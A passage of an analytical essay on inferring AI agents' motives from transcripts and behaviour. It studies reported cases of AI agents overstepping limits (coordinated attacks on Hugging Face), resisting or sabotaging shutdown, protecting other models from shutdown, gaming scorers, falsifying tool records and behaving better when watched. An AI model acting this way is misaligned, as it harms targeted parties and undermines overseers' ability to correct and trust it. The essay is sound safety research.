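| Give up afterwards | 0 | −3 |
| Give up at the start | 0 | 0 |

A run that ends in a fix earns a total of 10 under either reward function, and a run that ends in giving up earns 0, even though the agent seems to value reproducing bugs for its own sake under Reward 2. The maximum-entropy formula depends only on a run's total reward, so it gives every run the same probability under both functions, and no number of runs can distinguish the two functions.

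*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general rule for agents that choose noisily but favour better actions. Behaviour determines the reward only up to a change of the form

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s') \mid s,a] - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $\beta$ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards, and $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. In the example, $\beta$ is 1, and $\Phi$ is 3 once the agent has reproduced the bug and 0 otherwise.

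The two rewards can still lead to different behaviour if the environment changes. Suppose a new harness hands the job to a second agent as soon as the first has reproduced the bug. An agent with Reward 2 still earns 3 for reproducing it, but an agent with Reward 1 now has no reason to do so.

### What if the agent's rationality is unknown?

Amin and Singh (2016) showed that an observer who sees the agent's optimal policy in a wide enough range of environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity, apart from harmless changes such as doubling every reward. Their result assumes that the agent acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is.

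*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes an agent by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows $\pi$ and has to infer both $p$ and $R$. But for any policy there is a planner that returns that policy whatever the reward function is, so every reward function is compatible with every policy.

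A coding agent that reliably fixes bugs therefore has at least four descriptions:

| Planner | Reward | What the description amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward | $R$: working code | It wants working code and is good at producing it |
| Minimises the reward | $-R$: broken code | It wants broken code and always does the worst thing for that aim |
| Ignores the reward | 0 everywhere | It wants nothing and just follows its policy |
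| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy would do, 0 for anything else | It wants only to act exactly as it does |

The second description sounds absurd for a bug-fixer, but Armstrong and Mindermann give a case where two plausible goals are exact opposites and still lead to the same action. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one of the 990 hands Bob could have beats hers, but he has been betting very confidently. She may want his money, and call because the cards make her likely to win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and call because his confidence makes her think he has the one hand that beats hers.

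#### Does simplicity settle it?

An observer might hope to choose the simplest description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and argue that this doesn't single out the sensible pair:

1. Any program that produces a planner and a reward can also produce the policy, by applying one to the other. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
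2. A program for the policy needs only a few more instructions to produce either of the last two descriptions in the table. These are therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. Turning "maximises $R$" into "minimises $-R$" takes two changes of sign, so these descriptions are about equally simple.
4. A sensible account of a person's goals is probably much longer than the minimum, because it has to separate preferences from biases. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and the account would have to specify how much more.

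The fourth step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. Their evidence shows that a sensible account is complex, but the policy is complex too. If goals and imperfect planning produce a person's behaviour, the shortest program for that behaviour might contain them. This objection seems stronger for some artificial agents. A traditional chess program scores positions and searches for moves that lead to high scores, and it is hard to imagine a much shorter program that makes all the same moves.

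Another objection is that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, since a "law" that lists everything that happens also describes the universe. Physicists do find simplicity useful, but they can set up new experiments, and a list of past events wouldn't predict the results. In Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so there are no new experiments to run.

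The third step doesn't depend on the conjecture, but "about equally simple" is open to some doubt. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit of program, a description 10 bits longer is 1,024 times less probable, and a clumsy double negative could add 10 bits. However, "minimise" need not take more bits than "maximise", and which description is shorter depends on the programming language, so length is a poor basis for deciding whether an agent wants working code or broken code.

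#### What extra assumptions can do

All four descriptions give the same action in every state, so someone who only wants to predict the agent doesn't need to choose between them. The choice matters to someone who wants to act on the agent's behalf, because helping it get $R$ is the opposite of helping it get $-R$. It also matters if developers intend to improve the agent's planning, because better planning would get more $R$ for an agent that pursues $R$ clumsily but would not help one that ignores its reward.

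Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People seem to share many of these, which would explain why they often agree about each other's motives. Looking inside the agent can also help. If Alice's decision procedure calculated her chance of winning from the cards and called when it was high, she would seem to want money. But this works only if the observer has correctly identified what the parts of the procedure represent, including which quantity is her chance of winning.

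An observer could assume that other agents plan much as it does. Kuhn and colleagues built a version of this assumption into their system, which penalises its model of the observed agent for departing from the networks of an agent it already has. They haven't tested how well the system works when the two agents are less alike.

Wrong assumptions about how an agent chooses its actions can lead to wrong conclusions about its reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews several results on this problem. A common assumption is that an agent chooses better actions exponentially more often. Even with unlimited data, this assumption leads to the right optimal policies only if the agent takes the best action more often than any other. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a tiny error in the model of the agent's rationality can cause an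 almost unlimited error in the inferred reward.

Schwarzer and colleagues avoid assuming a particular kind of rationality by training a network to infer rewards from behaviour, using many examples for which they already know the reward. The network performed almost as well as possible on an existing benchmark of suboptimal behaviour, and worked on simulated robot tasks with very poor demonstrations. But the new behaviour has to come from the same distribution as the training examples. An observer could create such examples by training coding agents on known rewards, but would still have to assume that the behaviour of the agent under study depends on its reward in the same way as theirs.

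### Changing the environment so that goals show sooner

Sometimes an observer can identify an agent's goal only after many steps. Keren, Gal and Karpas introduced *goal recognition design* in 2014 to shorten this delay. They measure the largest number of steps an agent can take on an optimal route before its goal becomes clear, which they call the *worst-case distinctiveness* of the environment. They then look for moves they can block to reduce this number without lengthening the optimal route to any goal.

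In a grid five squares wide and four high, an agent starts in the middle of the bottom row and heads for either the top left or the top right corner. It can't move diagonally, so the shortest route to either corner takes five steps, three up and two sideways. The agent can go straight up for three steps before it has to turn, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 3.

A barrier directly above the starting square reduces the number of ambiguous steps to 0. The agent must then start by moving left or right, which reveals its goal, and the shortest routes still take five steps. Placing the barrier one square higher would leave one ambiguous step.

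An agent can take many more ambiguous steps in the worst case than on average. On the original grid, each corner has ten shortest routes, and an agent that picks one at random takes only one ambiguous step on average. The barrier is therefore most useful against an agent that takes the ambiguous route, whether by chance or deliberately.

The guarantee applies only to agents that take a shortest route. With the barrier in place, an agent heading for the right-hand corner could step left, go up three squares and then cross to the right. This takes seven steps, and the first four fit a shortest route to the wrong corner. The barrier means that an agent needs more steps to hide its goal, but an agent willing to take them can now mislead the observer.

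A harness for coding agents could use the same idea by keeping the tests' expected answers in a separate file that an agent doesn't need for a proper repair. Opening the file would be an early sign that the agent might copy an answer, although a careful agent might also open it just to check.

### Choosing a probe

The observer can also leave the agent's usual environment alone and use a probe. To choose one, the observer can score each possible probe $x$ by how much disagreement to expect among the hypotheses:

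$$I(x) = H\Big[\sum_h P(h)\,\pi_h(\cdot \mid x)\Big] - \sum_h P(h)\,H\big[\pi_h(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

$P(h)$ is the observer's current belief in hypothesis $h$, and $\pi_h(\cdot \mid x)$ gives the probabilities of the agent's actions under that hypothesis. $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the observer's uncertainty about what the agent will do. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the observer knew which hypothesis was true. The difference is how much the observer can expect to learn about the hypotheses.

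The table compares three probes for an observer who thinks "reproduce first" and "patch first" are equally likely. The probabilities are invented.

| Probe | Probability of starting with a script under "reproduce first" | Under "patch first" | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the tests pass despite the bug | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.62 bits |
| The report asks for a script | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.14 bits |
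| The report is too vague to act on | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

One bit of information would be enough to tell the two hypotheses apart. The vague report makes the agent's action as unpredictable as possible, but it can't help distinguish the hypotheses because both make the same prediction. An observer who looked only for situations with uncertain outcomes would choose it first.

The same formula shows which ambiguities probes can resolve. A probe with a tight time limit would distinguish the agent that deletes failing tests from the one that doesn't, and the harness that hands over the job would distinguish Reward 1 from Reward 2. But "maximises $R$" and "minimises $-R$" predict the same action in every situation, so every probe scores zero for telling them apart. Showing Bob's cards to Alice would reveal whether she wants to win only if we assume she acts sensibly on what she sees.

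### Did probing help in RevengeBench?

RevengeBench's learners probed a hidden program by writing opponents for it to play, so they could reach a state only through the game's moves. To measure the value of probing, Rahmani and colleagues ran four models on all five games with and without it. The models received recordings of ordinary games in both conditions.

| Model | Mean reduction in action distance from probing | Pattern across the games |
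|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.052 | Improved in all five |
| GPT-5 | 0.013 | Improved in four, by the researchers' count |
| GPT-5.4-mini | About 0 | Gains and losses cancelled out |
| Gemma 4 31B | About 0 | Gains and losses cancelled out |

Rahmani and colleagues report that probing improved recovery in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game, but the distances they publish for each combination show that five got worse, so at most 15 improved. The largest change was an increase in distance for GPT-5.4-mini in BattleSnake, from 0.21 without probing to 0.32 with it.

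Averaged over all 20 combinations, the gain was 0.013, with a standard deviation of 0.046. If the combinations are independent, the standard error is about 0.010, so the overall gain could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek's improvement in every game is better evidence of a real gain, but its largest gain, like GPT-5's, was in Halite, where repeated runs on the same target gave very inconsistent results.

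The recordings alone were enough for most of what GPT-5 recovered. Its average distance was 0.16 without probing and 0.15 with it.

Rahmani and colleagues conclude that probing helps models that are strong enough to use it. Their examples suggest that stronger models design more informative probes. For BattleSnake, GPT-5 designed an opponent that avoided walls and occupied squares, so that games would last longer and show the target in more varied situations. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing. Some probes also failed to run, which used up part of the learner's budget and produced no information. The link to strength is tentative, though, because only four models were tested and their results don't consistently follow it. Gemma recovered about as much as DeepSeek in the main tests but gained nothing from probing, and GPT-5 gained much less than DeepSeek despite being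 the best of the four at recovery.

Probing was also easier here than it would be with many real agents, because the targets were fixed programs that didn't react to it.

### Agents that know someone is watching

If an agent can tell whether someone is observing it, that information is part of its state, and its policy may assign different probabilities to the same action when it is observed and when it isn't. The observer's record contains only the observed case. Collecting more traces doesn't help unless some come from runs in which the agent believes nobody is watching.

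Suppose an honest coding agent repairs a function properly 95% of the time, and a test-gaming agent does so only 20% of the time when it thinks it is unobserved. If an observer initially considers the two agents equally likely, ten proper repairs in a row raise the odds of honesty to about 5.8 million to one. But if the test-gaming agent makes proper repairs 90% of the time when it thinks someone is watching, the same ten repairs give odds of only 1.7 to one, or a probability of 63%. An observer who wrongly used the 20% figure in this second case would be far too confident that the agent was honest.

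This can happen even if the agent detects observation imperfectly. It only has to behave better in situations that look like tests, and a probe may look more like a test than ordinary work does.

An agent that knows about the observer can also make inference easier if it wants to be understood. Schwarzer and colleagues mention earlier research on demonstrators who choose actions to reveal their goal. On the open grid, a cooperative agent heading for the right-hand corner would turn right immediately. But a deceptive agent could give the same kind of signal, so the observer has to know whether the agent is cooperating before relying on the signal.

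### When is the ambiguity harmless?

An observer doesn't need to find the true policy or reward if every hypothesis that fits the trace predicts the same actions in the situations that matter.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) adopts this weaker aim for games in which one player, the follower, responds to the other. If the follower has four possible actions, its behaviour provides at most three independent comparisons between them, too few to determine a reward with five unknown weights. The aim is therefore to find a reward that would make the follower respond approximately as the true one does. Even this can be impossible if the learner has observed only one fixed pair of policies, because it has then seen how the follower responds to only one policy of the other player.

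Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show when an observer can rule out an action in a new environment. They assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise and has seen the results of every action. They also assume that the agent chooses the best action according to its own model of the world, and that this model is right about the effects of the agent's actions in the environment where the observer watched it.

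In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. The details below follow from the probabilities they give. Forty percent of patients have healthy blood pressure, and for them treatment 1 always works, while treatment 0 works half the time. For everyone else, each treatment works a third of the time. The AI then starts treating patients who all have healthy blood pressure because of another drug they take.

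The AI may not choose treatment 1, even though it looks like the obvious choice. Nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients respond once a drug has corrected their blood pressure, and they may differ from people whose blood pressure was already healthy. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that fit all the observations. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The AI could hold either model, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

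The answer changes if most patients had healthy blood pressure to begin with. The second row is an invented variation with the same success rates among patients with healthy blood pressure. The lowest success rate the AI could expect from a treatment is the rate if it fails for everyone in the unobserved group, and the highest is the rate if it works for all of them.

| Patients with healthy blood pressure before the drug | Success the AI could expect from treatment 1 | From treatment 0 | Can the observer rule out treatment 0? |
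|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40–100% | 20–80% | No |
| 90% | 90–100% | 45–55% | Yes |

In the second row, the worst case for treatment 1 is better than the best case for treatment 0. The observer still doesn't know which model the AI has, but every possible model leads it to choose treatment 1. With these success rates, that holds whenever more than two-thirds of patients had healthy blood pressure before the drug. If treatment 0 were dangerous, this would be a useful safety guarantee, as long as the assumptions were true.

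By the same reasoning, before deploying a coding agent, the observer can take each hypothesis that still fits the traces, including the unlikely ones, and ask what the agent would do in the situations where a mistake would do the most harm. The observer doesn't need to choose between Rewards 1 and 2 if the agent will always finish its own jobs. If the developers plan to hand jobs over halfway, the observer needs to find out which is right, or at least test the new harness first.

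## How far can a transcript establish why an agent acted?

To say that a coding agent runs the tests because its instructions demand it is to predict that it would run them less often if the instructions didn't. A claim about motive is therefore partly a claim about runs that may never have happened. For an action $a$ and a supposed reason $G$, it says that

$$P(a \mid \text{agent expects } a \text{ to serve } G) \;>\; P(a \mid \text{agent does not expect this})$$

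with everything else unchanged. A transcript normally covers only the first condition. To learn about the second, the observer can rerun the agent, look for a moment when the reason happened to disappear, or rely on what the agent wrote about its own reasons.

Even a rerun can mislead if the agent has two reasons for an action and either is enough. Suppose the coding agent runs the tests both because it was told to and because it is checking its work. If the instruction is removed, the agent still runs the tests, and the observer might wrongly conclude that the instruction didn't matter. To detect this, the observer has to remove each reason separately, and then both together.

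Investigators of a recent attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face could not rerun the main model. In a dispute over models that interfered with a shutdown script, researchers could rerun the models as often as they liked.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

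In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report what they learned in six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

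The first 285 or so transcripts came from a search for signs of the break-in and later turned out to hold only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the last visit, OpenAI searched for runs that had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. To check how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more.

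Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did most of the reading. It searched the full set twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving people. The investigators then read some of the passages it selected.

Wijk and colleagues found that the automated judge often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the judge's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second automated review suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. This weakness is particularly important in a study of motive, because the judge may report an agent's excuses as its actual reasons.

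### Did the agents want answers or the scorer?

An early explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, was that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most were trying to find out how the automated scorer worked.

The best evidence offered is that, within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they had no need to steal one. They did not submit these flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

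A stolen solution could still have helped an agent if it showed how to break in by the intended route. But many of the agents had impossible tasks and were already confident that no such route existed, so information about the scorer was more useful to them.

GPT-5.6 Sol also labelled the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several labels.

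| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the first two labels, so these labels do little to separate the two explanations. When limited to one main reason per agent, the model chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they add that the two reasons were often hard to tell apart because records of other runs might also reveal how the scorer worked. The agents had also been reading the same message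 board, so their similar explanations are not independent evidence. If either reason alone would have been enough for most of these agents, it would be wrong to single out one as the motive.

The behaviour of one agent, which coordinated much of the work on the board, came close to a natural experiment. It hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the software it had to break into, and asked others to look for a connection. They found none, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as we would expect if the connection had been its reason for taking part. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

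Wijk and colleagues also looked for signs that the agents thought the attack was part of their task. In scans of 10 to 30 transcripts at a time, they found agents writing that the attack was out of scope, and none concluding that OpenAI intended it. The agents might instead have been following orders from one another. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but the agreed scope of the investigation excluded this question.

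Some agents clearly acted for the others' benefit. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and a few agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs. These agents could also have been interested in the scorer, because an agent could study it on behalf of the group.

A rerun could have tested the main finding directly. The investigators could have convinced some agents that Hugging Face held solutions but nothing about the scorer. Agents after the scorer should then have lost interest, while agents after solutions should have carried on. But OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The conclusion about the scorer therefore rests on what the agents knew, did and wrote.

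### Where OpenAI's account differs

In its own technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. It also describes agents trying to hide their cheating from the evaluator, so the two accounts share many elements and differ mainly in which they put first. The difference matters for prevention because keeping solutions out of reach would remove the motive OpenAI describes, but might do little to stop agents with impossible tasks that are trying to outwit an imagined scorer.

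OpenAI could also compare agents in different conditions. No model had solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. This is good evidence that most agents would not have taken part if their tasks had been solvable. It doesn't show what they wanted from Hugging Face, because an agent with an impossible task might look for either a solution or a way around the scorer.

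After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt OpenAI uses for its products. OpenAI changed both at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered. OpenAI had shut down the main model by 25 July, so the test may not have used that model.

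OpenAI's training records suggest that an agent might also explore any system within reach out of a habit learned in training, without expecting to find anything in particular. Over the training runs that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly cheated and probed their surroundings, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a hidden piece of software, but instead gained access to the original, copied it and earned the reward. Wijk and colleagues noticed that many agents had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them, which fits this explanation.

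The two accounts also disagree about whether agents tampered with the record. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had falsified a recorded tool call or its output. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. The falsified entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, so they probably don't affect the conclusions about motive, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to find.

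### The dispute over shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a set of simple problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. If a model answered later problems anyway, Palisade counted it as having resisted shutdown.

In Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of its first 100 runs. After Palisade added an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sabotaged it in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

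These actions can't show whether a model was trying to survive or trying to finish the problems, because both required it to stay on. Google DeepMind's interpretability team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's set-up and concluded, in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, that the model was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the team changed the prompt to say that complying with the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

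Palisade also tested stricter prompts. In one, described in Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, it told models to allow the shutdown even if their task was unfinished, and to put this before any other instruction. Stricter prompts mostly reduced resistance, but o3 and Grok 4 still resisted, and Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97%.

Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, usually carries more authority.

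A third kind of test removes the conflict between the task and the shutdown. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* describes simple scenarios of this kind, in which models complied every time.

The table compares these results with what three explanations would lead us to expect.

| Change to the prompt | Confusion about priorities | A drive to finish the task | A general drive to keep running | Result |
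|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say that shutdown comes first | Resistance stops | Resistance may continue | Resistance may continue | Stopped in Gemini 2.5 Pro, continued in o3 and Grok 4 |
| Move the instruction to the system prompt | Resistance falls | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Resistance rose |
| Remove the conflict with the task | Resistance stops | Resistance stops | Resistance may continue | Models complied |

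Confusion about priorities fits Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour well but poorly explains Grok 4's, which resisted almost every time even when told clearly which instruction took priority. A drive to finish the task fits more of the results. In a later paper, Palisade says that models subverted the shutdown to complete their task, so the two groups disagree less about whether the models were trying to survive than about whether clearer instructions are enough.

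In the discussion under *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, one commenter objected that "ambiguity" wasn't the best explanation even for Gemini. A model might recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals, but not consider this a strong enough reason to disobey an explicit order. Clearer orders would then stop the resistance without removing the motive. Another commenter replied that a narrow motive to stay on until the task was done could explain the results, so they were little evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. Removing the conflict between finishing the task and shutting down is a better, though imperfect, test of the general tendency, because a direct order to shut down could still override it.

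In Anthropic's tests of whether models would resort to blackmail, some did so when the only pressure on them was the threat of replacement, which is harder to attribute to an unfinished task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical assessment, accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations but warns against generalising from those cases. It notes that most of the results for twelve of Palisade's thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. These results leave open whether future systems would resist when the consequences were catastrophic.

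#### Later models

Newer models have shown a related behaviour that the task explanation does not obviously cover. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports on experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had a history of good interactions. Gemini 3 Pro showed the most extreme behaviour overall.

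A Google DeepMind team found that models almost never schemed or sabotaged anything to preserve themselves when the prompt didn't stress the importance of their goal. But Song, whose team ran the experiments on whether models protect other models, told Fortune that her prompts didn't stress the goal's importance either. The two findings are compatible, because a model could protect another without any drive to preserve itself. The Hugging Face agents that risked their own runs for the group are an example, although several of them believed they had already failed their tasks and had little to lose.

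### What does written reasoning add?

The Hugging Face agents would have been very hard to understand from their actions alone. They spent days trying to get past a transcript check that did not exist, even though they had the flags. Their reasoning showed that they believed the check was real. It also showed that many of them knew the attack was outside their task. One refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

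The agents' openness gives some grounds for trusting this reasoning. They wrote about deceiving the scorer, which they would have had reason to leave out if they had expected the scorer to read it. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned not to worry about whether their reasoning was being read, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, models trained differently may be less candid.

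The investigators also searched the transcripts for agents planning to falsify their reasoning to fool the scorer, and found no evidence of it. This is only modestly reassuring, because their first search for deception had missed the falsified tool calls. Searching an agent's text also can't reveal a reason it acted on but never wrote down.

Reasoning can be hard to interpret even when it is honest. The agents wrote in a compressed style, and the investigators marked some passages as guesses at the meaning. OpenAI limited the investigators to 30 word-for-word excerpts, so outside readers must rely on paraphrases for much of the rest. An agent also may not act on an intention it states. One agent wrote that it would honour a promise to sacrifice its run for the group, but the investigators weren't certain whether it did.

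An agent's reasoning can help detect misbehaviour even if it doesn't fully explain the agent's motives. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI reached this conclusion after studying the incident, so the claim is weaker evidence that the system would catch an unfamiliar kind of attack.

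Google DeepMind's study shows a more reliable way to use reasoning as evidence of motive. The researchers found a possible reason in what Gemini wrote, then changed the prompt to see whether the behaviour changed too. If the resistance had continued, they would have had grounds to doubt either Gemini's explanation or their reading of it.

### The evidence that changed the conclusions

In the Hugging Face case, a more complete record made the biggest difference. After their first visit, the investigators said that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. The larger set of transcripts let them match messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and revealed the falsified tool calls. It also showed them, though only on their third visit, that "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, was an agent's name. They had taken it for a stage of a project.

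In the shutdown case, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had both resisted in the same kind of test. Repeated trials with changed instructions showed that a clear order of priorities was enough to stop Gemini 2.5 Pro from resisting, but not Grok 4. A closer reading of the original runs could not have shown this difference.

METR wants AI companies to log incidents like the Hugging Face attack and investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the main questions would be what motives lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. To answer the first question with evidence beyond transcripts, companies would have to keep the model involved available for controlled reruns, in an environment where it could do no further harm.

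## How can abstraction hide behaviour that matters for safety?

Most methods described so far shorten a trace before they analyse it. They replace commands with labels, routines with single steps, similar runs with a cluster, or a transcript with a page of prose. Each replacement discards detail, and sometimes that detail is the only sign of danger.

Some abstractions lose no information. When Rahmani and colleagues compare a recovered poker program with its target, they treat checking and calling as the same action. A player can check only when there is no bet to match and call only when there is one, so anyone who knows the state of the game can tell which the player did.

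### Merged actions and states

Suppose two coding agents are alike except that one file read in 200 by the second agent opens a file of credentials, meaning passwords and access keys. The first agent never opens that file. An observer labels every read "read file". The probability of a label is the sum of the probabilities of the actions it covers:

$$P(\ell \mid s) = \sum_{a:\,f(a)=\ell} \pi(a \mid s)$$

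Here $f$ maps actions to labels and $\ell$ is one of the labels. If the two agents read files equally often, and what they read doesn't change what they do next, these sums are the same for both. Every labelled trace then has the same probability under either agent, so by Bayes' rule no number of traces will change the observer's beliefs. A better clustering method or judge model wouldn't help if it worked only from the labels.

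The agents are easy to tell apart from their full traces. If the second agent makes 600 reads, the chance that at least one is of the credentials file is $1 - 0.995^{600}$, or about 0.95. One such read identifies the second agent. If the two agents were equally likely at the start, 600 reads without one give odds of about 20 to one in favour of the first.

Rahmani and colleagues use similarly coarse labels to study how the learners in RevengeBench spend their steps. A program looks for keywords in each command and labels it as probing, writing, executing, reading or other, in that order of priority. This is enough for their purpose, such as showing that Gemma 4 31B wrote files more often than it did anything else and seldom ran a program. But if a learner had found and opened the hidden target's code, the program would have labelled the command "reading", the same as for a game record, or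 "writing" if the learner had copied the code by redirecting its text into a new file.

Merging states can also hide unsafe behaviour. If the state description omits whether an agent is working on a test copy of a database or the live one, deleting the live database looks as harmless as deleting the copy.

The remedy is to split the label or the state along the distinction that matters. In the credentials example, one extra label is enough.

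### Events inside a routine

A model that treats a whole routine as one step can fail to record what happens during it, or record it without using it. The camera-tracking system of Bui and colleagues recorded what people did in the laboratory but could not use it to infer which exit they were heading for. The system had only one policy for a laboratory visit, so it treated people heading for the left and right ends of the corridor as following the same policy there.

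The system's estimate of one person's exit barely changed from time slice 50, when he was in the laboratory, until he left more than two minutes later, at about slice 310. His movements may have held clues to his exit, but the model was built on the assumption that they didn't.

Bui and colleagues note that different groups of laboratory users could have different policies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that administrators make up 60% of people heading for the left exit and 20% of those heading for the right. Administrators use the server on 90% of visits, and everyone else uses it on 10%. The probability of using the server is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 for someone heading left and 0.26 for someone heading right. If the exits start out equally likely, seeing the person use the server raises the probability of the left exit from 50% to 69%. A model that used a single policy for all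 laboratory users would leave it at 50%.

The loss is more serious when the record keeps only the beginning and end of each routine. Suppose a coding agent switches off a monitoring script, runs the tests and switches the script back on. This leaves the project in the same state as an ordinary test run would, so the record contains the same single step, "test", in both cases.

*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in the design of agents. Its example is a robot that carries a package through a warehouse where forklifts and people are moving. A high-level planner uses only a map of the rooms to choose which exit the robot should aim for. A separate low-level policy steers the robot through each room. Every room has a set of "bad" states, such as a collision, and a low-level policy succeeds only if it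 reaches the chosen exit without entering one. The planner receives the probability of success, so the risk of a collision inside a room affects the plan even though the map doesn't show what happens there.

Small risks inside each routine also add up. If a robot has a 1% chance of a collision in every room, its chance of at least one collision across ten rooms is 9.6%. An observer can attach to each routine a list of the serious events that occurred during it. In the testing example, the step would become "test, with monitoring switched off".

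### Rare runs in a large cluster

Grouping similar runs tends to hide the unusual ones. Suppose the agent deletes a failing test in 5 of the 250 runs in a cluster. The average is 0.02 deletions per run, so a description of the typical run will include none. Someone who reads ten of the runs at random has only a 19% chance of seeing a deletion. Automata can omit such cases entirely, since the method of Cho and colleagues drops most transitions that occur only once in a large collection.

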